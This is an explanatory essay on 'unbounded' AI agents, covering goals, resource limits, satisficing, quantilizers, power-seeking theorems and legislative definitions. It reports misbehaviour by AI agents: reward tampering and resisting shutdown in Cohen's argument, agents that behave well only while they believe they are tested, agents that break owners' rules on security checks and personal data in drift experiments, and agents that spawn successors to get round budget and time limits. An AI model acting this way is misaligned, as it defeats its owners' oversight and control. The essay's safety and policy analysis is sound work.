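# Unbounded AI agents: what the notion means and why it is hard to specify in law

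## What it means to call an AI agent unbounded

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes a series of actions toward a goal with limited human involvement. Researchers and campaigners call an agent "unbounded" when nothing limits what it pursues, what it may use or what it may do. Some also use the word when limits may well exist but nobody can show where they are. Over roughly a decade, the idea has moved from arguments among AI safety researchers into proposals for legislation. It has also gained several meanings, and an agent that fits one does not always fit the others.

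### AI agents

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. On its own, the model only responds with text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the harness and scaffold that developers put around it. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the outcomes back in, and the scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. The user adds an instruction in ordinary language, and the system then runs in a loop. The model selects a step based on the instruction and the record of what has happened so far, the harness carries out the step and returns the result, and the model selects the next step.

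The loop separates an agent from a chatbot. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the loop also means the model determines the actions, their order and their number while the agent is running, so two runs on the same task may differ. There is therefore no list of steps that a person could review beforehand to limit the agent.

Nor is there an agreed line between agents and other software. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), did not try to draw one. They described four characteristics that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

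- It pursues complex, longer-term goals, where a less agentic system does single, well-defined tasks.
- It copes with complicated environments, in which many actions are possible and the next event is hard to predict.
- It makes its own plan and adapts it.
- It acts directly, where a less agentic system gives a person information or advice to act on.

By this measure, a program that breaks into a computer network on its own is more agentic than a chatbot that advises a human hacker, and a "CEO-AI" that runs a whole company is more agentic than an assistant that books flights. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses a similar list, which includes the ability to reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so.

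Being unbounded is separate from being highly agentic, because none of these four characteristics concerns whether an agent has limits. The CEO-AI could score high on all four and still have a fixed budget and a contract that ends in December.

### Bounds

A bound is a limit on an agent's goals, resources, actions or effects that holds whatever the agent tries, so a limit the agent can get around is not a bound.

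Suppose the owner of a small kitchenware shop tells an AI agent to raise the shop's profit and gives it the logins to the shop's bank account and an account with a cloud provider. The agent can change prices on the website, write to suppliers, buy advertising, pay freelancers and rent more cloud computers, on which it could run copies of itself. If the owner gets nervous about money, they could instruct the agent to spend no more than $500 a month, or they could replace its bank login with a prepaid card that has $500 on it.

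The model reads the added line along with a lot of other text, and it may misread the line, lose track of it, or reason its way to an exception for this month. A payment on the card fails once the money is gone, regardless of how the agent reasons. Only the card is a bound, and it stops being one if the agent can persuade the bank to extend a line of credit.

The same test applies to the safeguards developers already use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* lists "internal guardrails" among the usual parts of an agent, meaning checks that the developer instructs the agent to apply to its own behavior. These may work well, but they are still instructions. An approval checkpoint in the harness comes closer to a bound, because code outside the model blocks the step until a person approves it. Limits of some kind are normal in commercial use. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists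 permissions, safety and cost among the constraints on real tasks.

Incompetence can also look like a bound. At the CSET workshop in May 2024, participants asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. An agent that clumsy would do limited harm to the kitchenware shop. But this limit lasts only until somebody puts a better model into the same scaffolding, which may take an afternoon.

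### Four senses of the word

Calling the shop's agent unbounded could mean that its goal has no end, that it has no limit on what it may use, that it has no limit on what it may do or bring about, or that nobody knows the limit of its abilities. All four are true of the owner's original setup, so they are easy to treat as one property, but changing the setup can make some of them false while others stay true.

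The first thing that can be unbounded is an agent's goal. An agent told to "raise the shop's profit" never finishes, because any profit could be higher. By contrast, *Task goal*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, describes a "task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited time and in a limited part of space. An agent with an open-ended goal can still have a spending limit. If the shop's owner hands over only the $500 prepaid card and sets the cloud account to shut off at $50, the agent can spend at most $550 while it pursues higher profit.

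In the reverse case, the agent is told to bring March's profit to $3,000 and stop, but it has the bank login again and the cloud account has no cap. The goal is now bounded, but the agent's means are limited only by the shop's savings and credit. It could spend all the savings on discounted stock and still report a good profit for March, because the shop doesn't record stock as a cost until it sells it.

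A tight budget does little to limit an agent's actions, because many harmful actions are cheap. With a fixed target and $500, the agent can still send ten thousand emails with false stories about the shop across the street. Limiting the kind of action an agent can take, such as allowing only online actions, doesn't necessarily limit its effects. Toner and colleagues describe a bot that manages a store's inventory purely over the internet but could hire people through online platforms and order physical goods to any address.

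The reverse is also possible. Suppose the harness accepts only one type of action, setting a new price for one of forty products, within ten percent of its price on the day of installation. The agent can have an open-ended goal and calculate all year, using any amount of computing the owner pays for on machines with no internet connection, but it can only adjust those forty prices within that range.

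Whether a harness really confines a shop's AI agent depends on what the agent is able to do. It might find a flaw in the harness, or write a product note that persuades an employee to paste in a password. If nobody has tested for this or proved anything about it, the owner has set limits without knowing whether they hold. The agent is then unbounded in the sense that nobody knows what it could do, and careful settings do not change that. An old-fashioned reordering program, which is hardly an AI agent, is bounded in this sense even if it can spend the shop's entire bank balance. An engineer can read its few hundred lines of code and establish that the worst it could do is spend all the money on unneeded stock.

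Each meaning of "unbounded" requires different evidence. The instruction shows whether the goal has an end, provided the agent pursues the goal as instructed. Account settings and access rights show the agent's resources and permitted actions. Its effects have to be traced in the world, and establishing a ceiling on its ability requires testing or proof.

### Unlimited computation and lack of supervision

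Economists and computer scientists used "bounded" and "unbounded" to describe limits on reasoning, a different sense of the words, long before people worried about AI agents. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon criticized the textbook assumption that people know every option, work out every consequence and choose the best. Real people have little time, partial information and a limited ability to calculate, so they go through the options and choose the first one that is good enough. Simon called this bounded rationality. An unbounded reasoner, by contrast, has all the computation it could use.

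Chess shows the difference between an unbounded agent and a bounded one. A short program could in principle find the best opening move by following every possible line of play to its end, but no computer that anyone could build would finish the search. Human players and real chess programs look some way ahead and estimate the rest. Alignment theorists still study imaginary programs that search exhaustively because, as *Unbounded analysis* argues, a person who could not solve a problem even with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. The same entry notes that "bounded agent" has come to mean a realistic agent in general.

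In that vocabulary every existing agent is bounded, so a statute that used it to ban unbounded agents would forbid nothing. The vocabulary can also mislead about which agents pose a risk. The exhaustive chess program is unbounded because it has unlimited computation, yet its job is only to name one move, which is harmless. The shop's agent counts as bounded, since it runs on a modest number of rented computers and takes shortcuts like any real reasoner, even though its goal has no end.

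Autonomy can also be confused with unboundedness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. It concerns supervision, and researchers generally treat it as separate from an agent's other properties. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) describes a 2025 framework by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that lists autonomy alongside efficacy (how directly the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. The agent that can only adjust forty prices might run unsupervised for a year, so it is highly autonomous but, if the harness holds, tightly bounded. Another agent might have little autonomy because the owner must click "approve" before each payment, but this requirement doesn't limit its payments if the owner approves whatever appears on the screen.

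### From tool AI to a policy demand

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky made an early attempt to describe powerful AI without the dangerous part. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticized a research charity for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent, and proposed "tool AI" as the alternative. Both kinds of system first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays the result and leaves the action to a person, as Google Maps does when it scores several routes and shows the best one. For the kitchenware shop, a tool would print a list of suggested prices. Karnofsky expected that programmers could nearly always separate calculating from executing. He answered the worry that a tool would need to gather data by saying that it takes its existing data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. It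 might also have a few safe, predetermined ways of collecting data itself, and people could give it more freedom as those proved reliable.

In the terms above, tool AI is a severe limit on actions, even with that allowance. *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay Mateusz wrote in 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, sums up the objections that followed. Agents are more useful than tools in many fields, so people have a reason to hand over the second step. The boundary of "tool" is fuzzy enough that a developer could technically respect it while defeating its purpose. And a sufficiently capable system might itself have reasons to become more like an agent, since acting helps to achieve goals. The objection about usefulness has held up best. Toner and colleagues report that in May 2024 Microsoft was already promising tools that would "act as independent agents" with less human intervention.

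*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes limiting an AI system's task rather than its ability to act. It models advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a task. A translation service may draw on extensive knowledge of history and chemistry, but it stops once it has translated the sentence it was given. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same title, Drexler had described AI systems as doing what someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The proposal was partly an answer to the standard AI-risk argument that an intelligent system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Drexler replied that they help only when the goal is indefinite in scope and duration, and that they waste effort when the task is short.

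The reply works for tasks that really are short, but not for every goal that sounds narrow. Drexler repeats the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's example of a system told to play the best possible game of chess, which could usefully turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler also imagined something close to the shop's agent at its worst, a learning system with free access to the internet and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a company's shares falling and then crash a power grid. Drexler never meant services to make such systems impossible. In the retrospective *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that dangerous agents could still emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

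Adam Shimi's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022), published by the AI safety company Conjecture, describes the whole problem of making AI safe as one of "unbounded atomic optimization". Optimization means pushing the world toward a chosen set of states. In computing, an operation is atomic if other processes can never catch it halfway. Shimi uses the word for a process that people cannot in practice interrupt, whether because it runs too fast or because stopping it would take an agreement that nobody can reach. "Unbounded" means "finite yet without a known limit", so Shimi's definition depends on what people know, whereas Drexler's limits were facts about the task. This matters because a builder can design buttresses for any load within a known range, but if the load is unknown, no number of buttresses is certain to be enough.

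Shimi's essay also shows that a modest goal guarantees little by itself. "Make me rich" might mean only that a bank account shows a ten-digit number. A strong enough optimizer that reaches the number still has reason to spend more effort making sure of it and keeping it there, with no obvious stopping point. The owner who asked for $3,000 in March "and stop" has some protection against this, though an agent could still go to great lengths to make sure of the $3,000 in March.

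From 2024, advocates called on governments to act on these ideas. In a passage that Mateusz quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark advocated moving ahead at full speed with tool AI and allowing every AI tool that meets national safety standards. The campaign group ControlAI made a justified limit on a system's abilities one of the conditions in its policy plan. In 2025, Mateusz's essay defined "Unbounded AI", in a similar spirit to Shimi, as AI for which nobody can justify an upper limit on capabilities that is low enough to rule out catastrophe.

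Researchers can use a word that has four meanings because each can explain which one they mean. A statute has to define the word so that people know what they may not do and courts know what they must enforce.

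## Unbounded goals

Of the four meanings, the one about goals looks the easiest to define, but "open-ended" covers three kinds of goal: one that the agent can always satisfy further, one with no end date, and one that the agent can finish but that still rewards unlimited effort to make sure it is finished. Defining an open-ended goal as one that can never count as finished does not capture these differences, and a remedy for one kind often does nothing for another.

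### Goals that do not end

The owner of the kitchenware shop could tell the agent, "Make as much profit as you can by March 31." This goal has an end date, but until then no amount of profit is enough. The goal "Keep the stockroom below 20°C" has no end date, but the agent can satisfy it completely on any given day, since 15 degrees is no better than 19.

A thermostat can do that job for decades without harming anyone because it does not plan. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "planning horizon" for how far ahead an agent looks when deciding what to do. A dog that comes when called looks ahead to a reward moments away, while people work hard now for a holiday next year. The stockroom goal becomes worrying in an agent with a twenty-year horizon, which would have to consider who might buy the building and switch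 it off. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* describes the extreme case, in which an AI pursues ingrained goals on its own "over arbitrary lengths of time".

The instruction to bring March's profit to $3,000 and stop has a finishing point and a date, but it shares a problem that Shimi saw in "make me rich". The agent can always do more to make sure it has succeeded, since a late invoice or a returned $400 mixer could still undo the result. A small version of this problem already occurs in systems of several AI agents. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents assigned to verify other agents' work commonly reject results that already satisfy the task, because they put too much weight on accepting only answers that are beyond doubt.

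### When it pays to stop

A simple model shows how much depends on the cost of effort. Suppose that x units of effort give the agent a probability of 1 − exp(−x) of reaching the $3,000. One unit gives 63%, two give 86% and five give 99.3%. Success is worth 1, and each unit of effort costs c, so the agent chooses x to maximize

1 − exp(−x) − cx.

After x units of effort, a little more adds value at the rate exp(−x) and subtracts it at the rate c. The agent continues as long as exp(−x) is larger than c, so it stops at x = ln(1/c). For c = 0.01, that is about 4.6 units, when it is 99% sure of success. If c is zero, it never stops, because exp(−x) keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The agent then has a use for every computer it can rent, even though its goal is as modest as before.

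If the goal is instead a profit that rises by one for each unit of effort x, the payoff is x − cx, or (1 − c)x, where c is the penalty per unit. This grows without limit for any c below 1. At a penalty of 0.01, the agent with the $3,000 target stops after 4.6 units of effort, but the agent that maximizes profit never stops. Penalizing effort can therefore keep an agent from working too long to make sure it has met a target, but it doesn't limit an agent that can always gain more by continuing.

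Even a tiny charge limits the agent's effort on the modest goal. Cutting c from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles that effort, to 9.2 units. The increase is this small partly because the chosen formula makes the chance of failure fall quickly. If the chance fell as 1/(1 + x), the agent would stop at 9 units for c = 0.01 and at 99 for c = 0.0001. More importantly, c includes only what the agent counts. Ten thousand emails with false stories do the shop across the street great harm, but they add almost nothing to c unless somebody has built that harm into the agent's calculation.

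### Satisficing

Satisficing, Simon's word for settling for what is good enough, gives an agent a threshold to reach instead of a quantity to maximize. If the threshold is only on profit, such as $3,000, the agent can still maximize its certainty of reaching it. It stops if the threshold is on certainty. When the owner asks for 95% confidence, the agent in the model stops after ln 20 (about 3.0) units of effort, even when effort is free.

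*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) would judge agents in general in a similar way. It treats the decision to stop as one more use of limited resources, and counts an agent as correct if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is less sympathetic but also offers support. It argues that people's power to override an agent hinders the agent whatever its goal is, but concedes that an agent that stops optimizing at a threshold may never take this into account.

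The weakness of a threshold is that it excludes only plans that are too poor. An agent could also be 95% confident of making $3,000 in March by selling mixers that do not exist. MIRI, the charity that Karnofsky had criticized under its earlier name, also objects in its post *New paper* (2015) that a satisficing agent might build a maximizing agent, since maximizing is a very effective way to meet a threshold.

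### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline makes everything after a certain date worthless to the agent. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a strict version on the Center for AI Policy's podcast. The agent works in episodes, in a sealed room with one person, and during each episode it cares only about that episode's reward. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, so the agent's advice reaches the world too late to affect any reward it cares about. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) proved in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that their agent eventually learns that it gains nothing by intervening in the outside world, given a formal assumption that they probed with experiments. Cohen admits that such an agent could not deal with the economy at high frequency,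 which rules out most of what the shop's owner wants from one.

If an agent is not confined to the sealed room, a deadline can make its behavior worse. An agent that cares about profit only until March 31 has an incentive to take payment in March for goods it cannot deliver in April. If it has made only $2,600 by March 30, a reckless bet may be its best chance. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that agents with few resources tend to act cautiously when their horizon is long and to seek risk when it is short, partly because they do not bear the full loss when they lose more than they have.

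Discounting reduces the value of future profit gradually instead of ignoring all profit after a cutoff. If each day's delay multiplies the value of a dollar by 0.99, a dollar a year from now counts for about 2.6 cents. The agent would still prefer a plan that earns forty times as much in a year to one that earns its profit today, and discounting doesn't limit how much profit it seeks today.

Shortening the horizon during training looks more practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that general limits on how hard an agent optimizes will reduce performance too much. It presents "myopic" training as more promising. In this method, developers never adjust the model based on outcomes beyond a limited time, so training does not reward elaborate schemes whose benefits come later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues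 in which myopic training, combined with feedback from an overseer, avoided multi-step cheating.

### Quantilizers

The remedies so far change the agent's goal or how long the agent pursues it. Another approach is to accept that the written goal is faulty and limit how strongly the agent pursues it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal reason to try this. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a stand-in for what people want will cause a catastrophe unless the stand-in contains an astronomical amount of information about their wishes. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same stand-in to make things better than they are now.

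Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI announced in that 2015 post, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the plans human shopkeepers would come up with, weighted by how likely they are to choose each one. The agent ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates shopkeepers, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to the things shopkeepers might do.

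Suppose a shopkeeper is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, and the one that promises the most profit is a fraud. The shopkeeper chooses it one time in 10,000, while a maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 1,000 plans, so it commits the fraud one time in 1,000. With q = 0.01, it does so one time in 100. In general, a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as it would be taken under the ordinary distribution. Because expected harm weights each action's harm by its probability, it can rise by at most the same factor. This also offers some protection against the agent that builds a maximizer, because shopkeepers rarely do that.

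The guarantee depends on how rare disastrous plans are in the ordinary distribution. If one ordinary plan in 100 is disastrous, a factor of 100 allows certain disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the idea as appealing but raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes each of three steps with q = 0.1, a harmful combination of steps can become 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behavior. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules it studies, so choosing at random from the top-ranked plans does not settle whether an agent will seek power.

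Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds if whatever the agent's score leaves out can only make things worse, or better by a limited amount. If the score may also leave out unlimited benefits, ordinary plans can have an acceptable average only because huge gains cancel huge losses. A quantilizer might then select just the plans with losses, so only plain imitation comes with a guarantee.

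Carey also trained quantilizers on people's recorded play in three simple control tasks and games, with between 380 and 3,835 recordings for each. One was a pinball game in which a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the quantilizers did better at the intended task than agents trained to maximize the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one, and not in pinball, where the guarantee applied. I would not base a law on these results. The method also has a more basic drawback, because an agent that stays close to ordinary behavior gives up many of the novel solutions that people want from AI.

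### The argument about long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that capable agents with distant goals are dangerous by default. Cohen defines a long-term planning agent in the podcast interview as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the ones it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The worry is about agents that do this far more effectively than people, and the paper proposes forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable ones.

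The argument begins with an agent that learns from reward, a number it receives and tries to increase. Suppose the shop's owner types a reward into a spreadsheet every evening. "Reward follows profit" and "reward follows the number in the spreadsheet" fit the agent's experience equally well. Cohen assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at thinking of such hypotheses and gathers information whenever this is worthwhile. He also assumes that it does not rule out the spreadsheet hypothesis in advance and that experimenting with its own inputs does not have extreme downsides. Such an agent will eventually try changing the number in the spreadsheet and find that this works. The worry predates Cohen's paper. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to Marcus Hutter in 2005 and Daniel Dewey in 2011, and admits that his own 2001 proposal to reward an AI for signs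 of human happiness could lead the AI to alter people so that they show more of those signs.

One objection is that training an agent with reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward. Cohen concedes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they chose, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. Cohen expects capable learning agents to be different, because an agent that stays open-minded about where reward comes from will collect more of it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that errors in approximation, estimation and optimization keep trained models from perfectly satisfying their objective. This weakens any argument about perfect maximizers, although the paper also argues that strong enough optimization would still favor agents that resist control.

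The next step in the argument is that people can withhold the agent's reward or switch the agent off. Even after the agent has set its reward to the maximum, the probability that somebody interferes is, in Cohen's words, "never going to go to zero", and the agent can always lower that probability by spending more energy. This is the $3,000 problem again, and here the extra effort may have almost no downside for the agent. A planner that pursues profit and receives no reward has the same problem, since it makes no profit once it is off.

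The longer an agent's time horizon, the more reward it would give up to prevent people from stopping it. Suppose it gets one unit of reward a day and estimates a 0.1% chance each day that people will stop it permanently before it collects that day's unit. Over a single day, this threat lowers its expected reward by 0.001 units. Over 1,000 days, it expects to collect about 632 units instead of 1,000, so it would give up as many as about 368 units to remove the threat at the start.

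That calculation leaves out the chance that the attempt fails. An agent that would probably lose a fight with its owners does better by cooperating, and Cohen's argument explicitly requires that the agent have some course of action it can expect to succeed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no agent can meet this requirement, because a broad aim like gaining power has too many possible plans to search. It also argues that forcing a language model to pursue one goal would make it less creative and so less capable. But an agent doesn't have to plan everything in advance. It can take a step, look at the result and plan again, as people do. *The Veto Variable* cautions, more modestly, that hardware failure, rival agents and lack of resources also threaten an agent's goals, and that an incentive to remove human control makes an agent more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee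 it. Cohen also accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even wonderful, but says that nobody knows how to build those.

It is hard to test whether an agent would escape human control, because the tester has to give it either a real chance to escape or a fake one. If the chance is real, the agent may succeed. If it is fake, the test works only while the agent is fooled, and an agent that sees through it has a reason to behave well until people deploy it. Cohen warns that researchers could collect years of good results on agents that do not notice the tests without learning anything about agents that do.

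A passed test is therefore weak evidence. A failed test is still informative, and testers can examine the model's internal activity as well as its behavior. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both in an agent that moved across a grid toward a target. The researchers could decode a rough map from the model's internal activity, with approximate positions for the agent and its target, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Detecting a hidden plan to escape control would be much harder than locating a target on a grid.

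### Whether today's agents have goals

The argument assumes an agent with a settled goal. For a language-model agent, "its goal" can mean the instructed goal, as written by the owner; a trained tendency that persists across many different instructions; or the goal an observer infers because it best explains the agent's behavior. An agent can be instructed to finish by Friday, have a trained tendency to please whoever writes to it, and act in ways that fit neither very well.

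Skeptics doubt that the trained part is a goal. *The Veto Variable* reports the view that current models are trained predictors whose "goals" belong to whatever character they are playing in a given context. It also cites the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that agents with goals stated in ordinary language are less likely to pursue some obscure substitute. In the 2024 interview, Cohen called language models reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because their strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training, which weakens that reassurance.

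*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It argues that a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles until it succeeds at a long task behaves as though it wants the result, and that there is little point in requiring more than this behavior. A comment on the essay objects that corporations achieve long-run goals even though the parts that do the work may not want any long-run goal. I think the comment is right about the parts, but the essay is right about the whole system, which is what acts in the world.

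Behavioral evidence suggests that an AI model can want something to a greater or lesser degree. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then measured how fully the model used those abilities on a larger task. It found that most models were not fully goal-directed.

### Experiments on goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's movement away from its original objective over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for it by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and the available stocks served one aim or the other. The agent then received news stories and emails that pressed for the opposite aim but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is how much less of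 its budget the agent invests as instructed under this pressure than without it, so a drop from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when instructed to minimize emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder test, the agent was told to make money first, as a means, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This imitates how a means could become an end. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of moneymaking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Filler text of equal length caused much less drift, so length alone did not explain it. Arike and colleagues suspect that models imitate the pattern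 of their own earlier actions, but call the evidence only suggestive.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test over 30 steps, with ten runs per experiment, and found almost no drift in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then handed the newer models a portfolio and transcript from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across all the fund experiments. In a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients first, most recovered after such a handover. The researchers also saw signs in some transcripts that a model had recognized the test, an ability that Cohen's argument about testing relies on.

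Without outside pressure, agents can now keep to a task for hours. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 108 video games from scratch, in runs that averaged about 1,000 calls to the model. A language model reviewed samples of their work and judged that 96% to 100% of the operations still served the task. Toward the end of the largest projects, one agent's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100% to 91.4%, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the game. These results make it hard to argue that agents inevitably drift from their task, especially since the system compressed their working record several times during the runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) identifies such compression as a way for an agent's objective to shift unnoticed.

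Experiments on coding agents most clearly separate the effects of instructions from those of trained tendencies. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row and a standing rule that favored one value over another, and repeated each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check, while comments in the code gave reasons to prioritize security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. It showed little drift when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in a more troubling direction. Despite a rule to anonymize personal data, it sometimes exported the data with names intact after reading comments about how useful the full records were. The programs were small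 and the choices artificially stark, but the owner's instruction was a poor predictor of what these agents would do by the end of the task sequence.

Resistance to drift also has drawbacks. As Menon and colleagues point out, the inability to hold a goal for long currently limits what a deceptive agent could do, and an agent that never drifts may also be harder to correct. Some changes are appropriate, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no accepted criterion for distinguishing drift from sensible adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring goal persistence inside the model and adjusting it with a kind of slider, but they have not yet shown that the slider works.

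## Unbounded resources

An open-ended goal gives an agent a use for more money, computers and time, but the agent still has to get them. No agent has infinite resources, so "unbounded resources" can only describe the limits on what an agent may use. An agent's resources may be unbounded because nobody set a limit, because the agent can raise the limit itself, or because the limit covers one resource but not others that could replace it.

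The shop's uncapped bank login illustrates the first problem, and a prepaid card with extendable credit the second. The third arises if the owner caps the cloud account at $50 but lets the agent hire freelancers, because the agent can then pay a freelancer to run the calculations on another computer.

Substitution also makes simple measures of computing unreliable. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run simulated online stores and capped each run at 4,000 turns (calls to the model). Claude Opus 4.7 completed the simulated year in 432 turns and Kimi K2.6 took 1,017, but Claude added far more text per turn, so each added roughly 450,000 tokens (word fragments) to its working record. A limit of 500 turns would have stopped Kimi about halfway through the year without affecting Claude.

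### Why a starting budget is not a bound

A card loaded with $500 limits the spending of the shop's agent only if sales revenue goes to an account the agent cannot use. If the agent can spend what it earns, the $500 is only its starting balance. At a return of 10% a week, all reinvested, it has 500 × 1.1⁵², or about $71,000, after a year. It also spends about $705,000 in total over that year, because it spends its whole balance every week.

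Few shops could keep that up, since a town needs only so many mixers. But the town's demand sets that limit, and the owner neither chose it nor knows what it is.

The owner could instead apply the $500 limit to what the agent holds, by taking away any surplus at the end of each week, or to what it spends each month. The results differ widely, even if the agent starts with $500 and earns 10% on every purchase in all three cases:

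| What the $500 limit covers | Total spent in a year | Held at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent receives at the start | about $705,000 | about $71,000 |
| Money the agent holds | $26,000 | $500 |
| Money the agent spends each month | $6,000 | $1,100 |

A limit on holdings still lets the agent spend and replace the same $500 fifty-two times. It also fails if it counts only cash, because the agent can keep its wealth as stock or prepaid advertising. A limit on spending is tighter here, but it lets savings build up, and the agent can spend them immediately if somebody lifts the limit. A law that requires a budget would have to specify which kind of limit it means.

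Limits on each agent also leave a gap if agents can start other agents. Suppose a cloud provider allows each agent $50, and every agent can start another each week with its own $50. Starting from one agent, there could be 1,024 after ten weeks with $51,200 between them, and none would have exceeded its limit. The provider can close this gap by making each new agent draw on the allowance of the one that started it. Time limits need a similar rule, or an agent due to stop on Friday could start a successor on Thursday that keeps running after the deadline.

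### Why many goals favor gaining resources

These gaps matter less if agents have no reason to use them. Drexler was answering the argument that almost any goal gives them one. Omohundro (2008) made this argument about self-improving AI systems. Bostrom (2012) called the general version the instrumental convergence thesis and limited it to sufficiently intelligent agents. For example, money helps an agent whether its goal is to sell mixers, map the seabed or win a chess tournament. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, giving a capable agent a harmless-sounding goal does not ensure that it will leave other people's resources alone.

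A useful resource is not always worth getting. Suppose a computer costs $50 and saves the shop $2 a day. It pays for itself after 25 days, so an agent whose task ends in ten days has no reason to buy it. This example illustrates Drexler's point about short tasks. An agent that has an open-ended goal and doesn't discount the future has a reason to make any purchase that eventually pays for itself, unless there is a better use for the money.

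Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on the state. They define a state's power as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose the shop's agent can spend its $500 now on a nonrefundable order of mixers, or keep the money and choose later between knives, pans and kettles. Its goal is unknown, so the four outcomes could rank in any of 24 orders. Mixers come first in 6 of them, and keeping the money is better in the other 18. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, mixers are worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other three is worth 0.75, so keeping the money gives the agent more power.

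The theorems extend this counting to larger problems. If one choice leaves open a copy of every future that another choice offers, and others besides, then at least as many ways of arranging the rewards among the states make the first choice optimal as make the second optimal. A switched-off agent has few futures left, so optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off.

### What the theorems assume

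The original theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally, which no real agent does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* removes both assumptions. It requires only that changing some parameter of the decision-maker, such as its goal, can redirect it toward different outcomes. This condition covers any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, even one that chooses badly.

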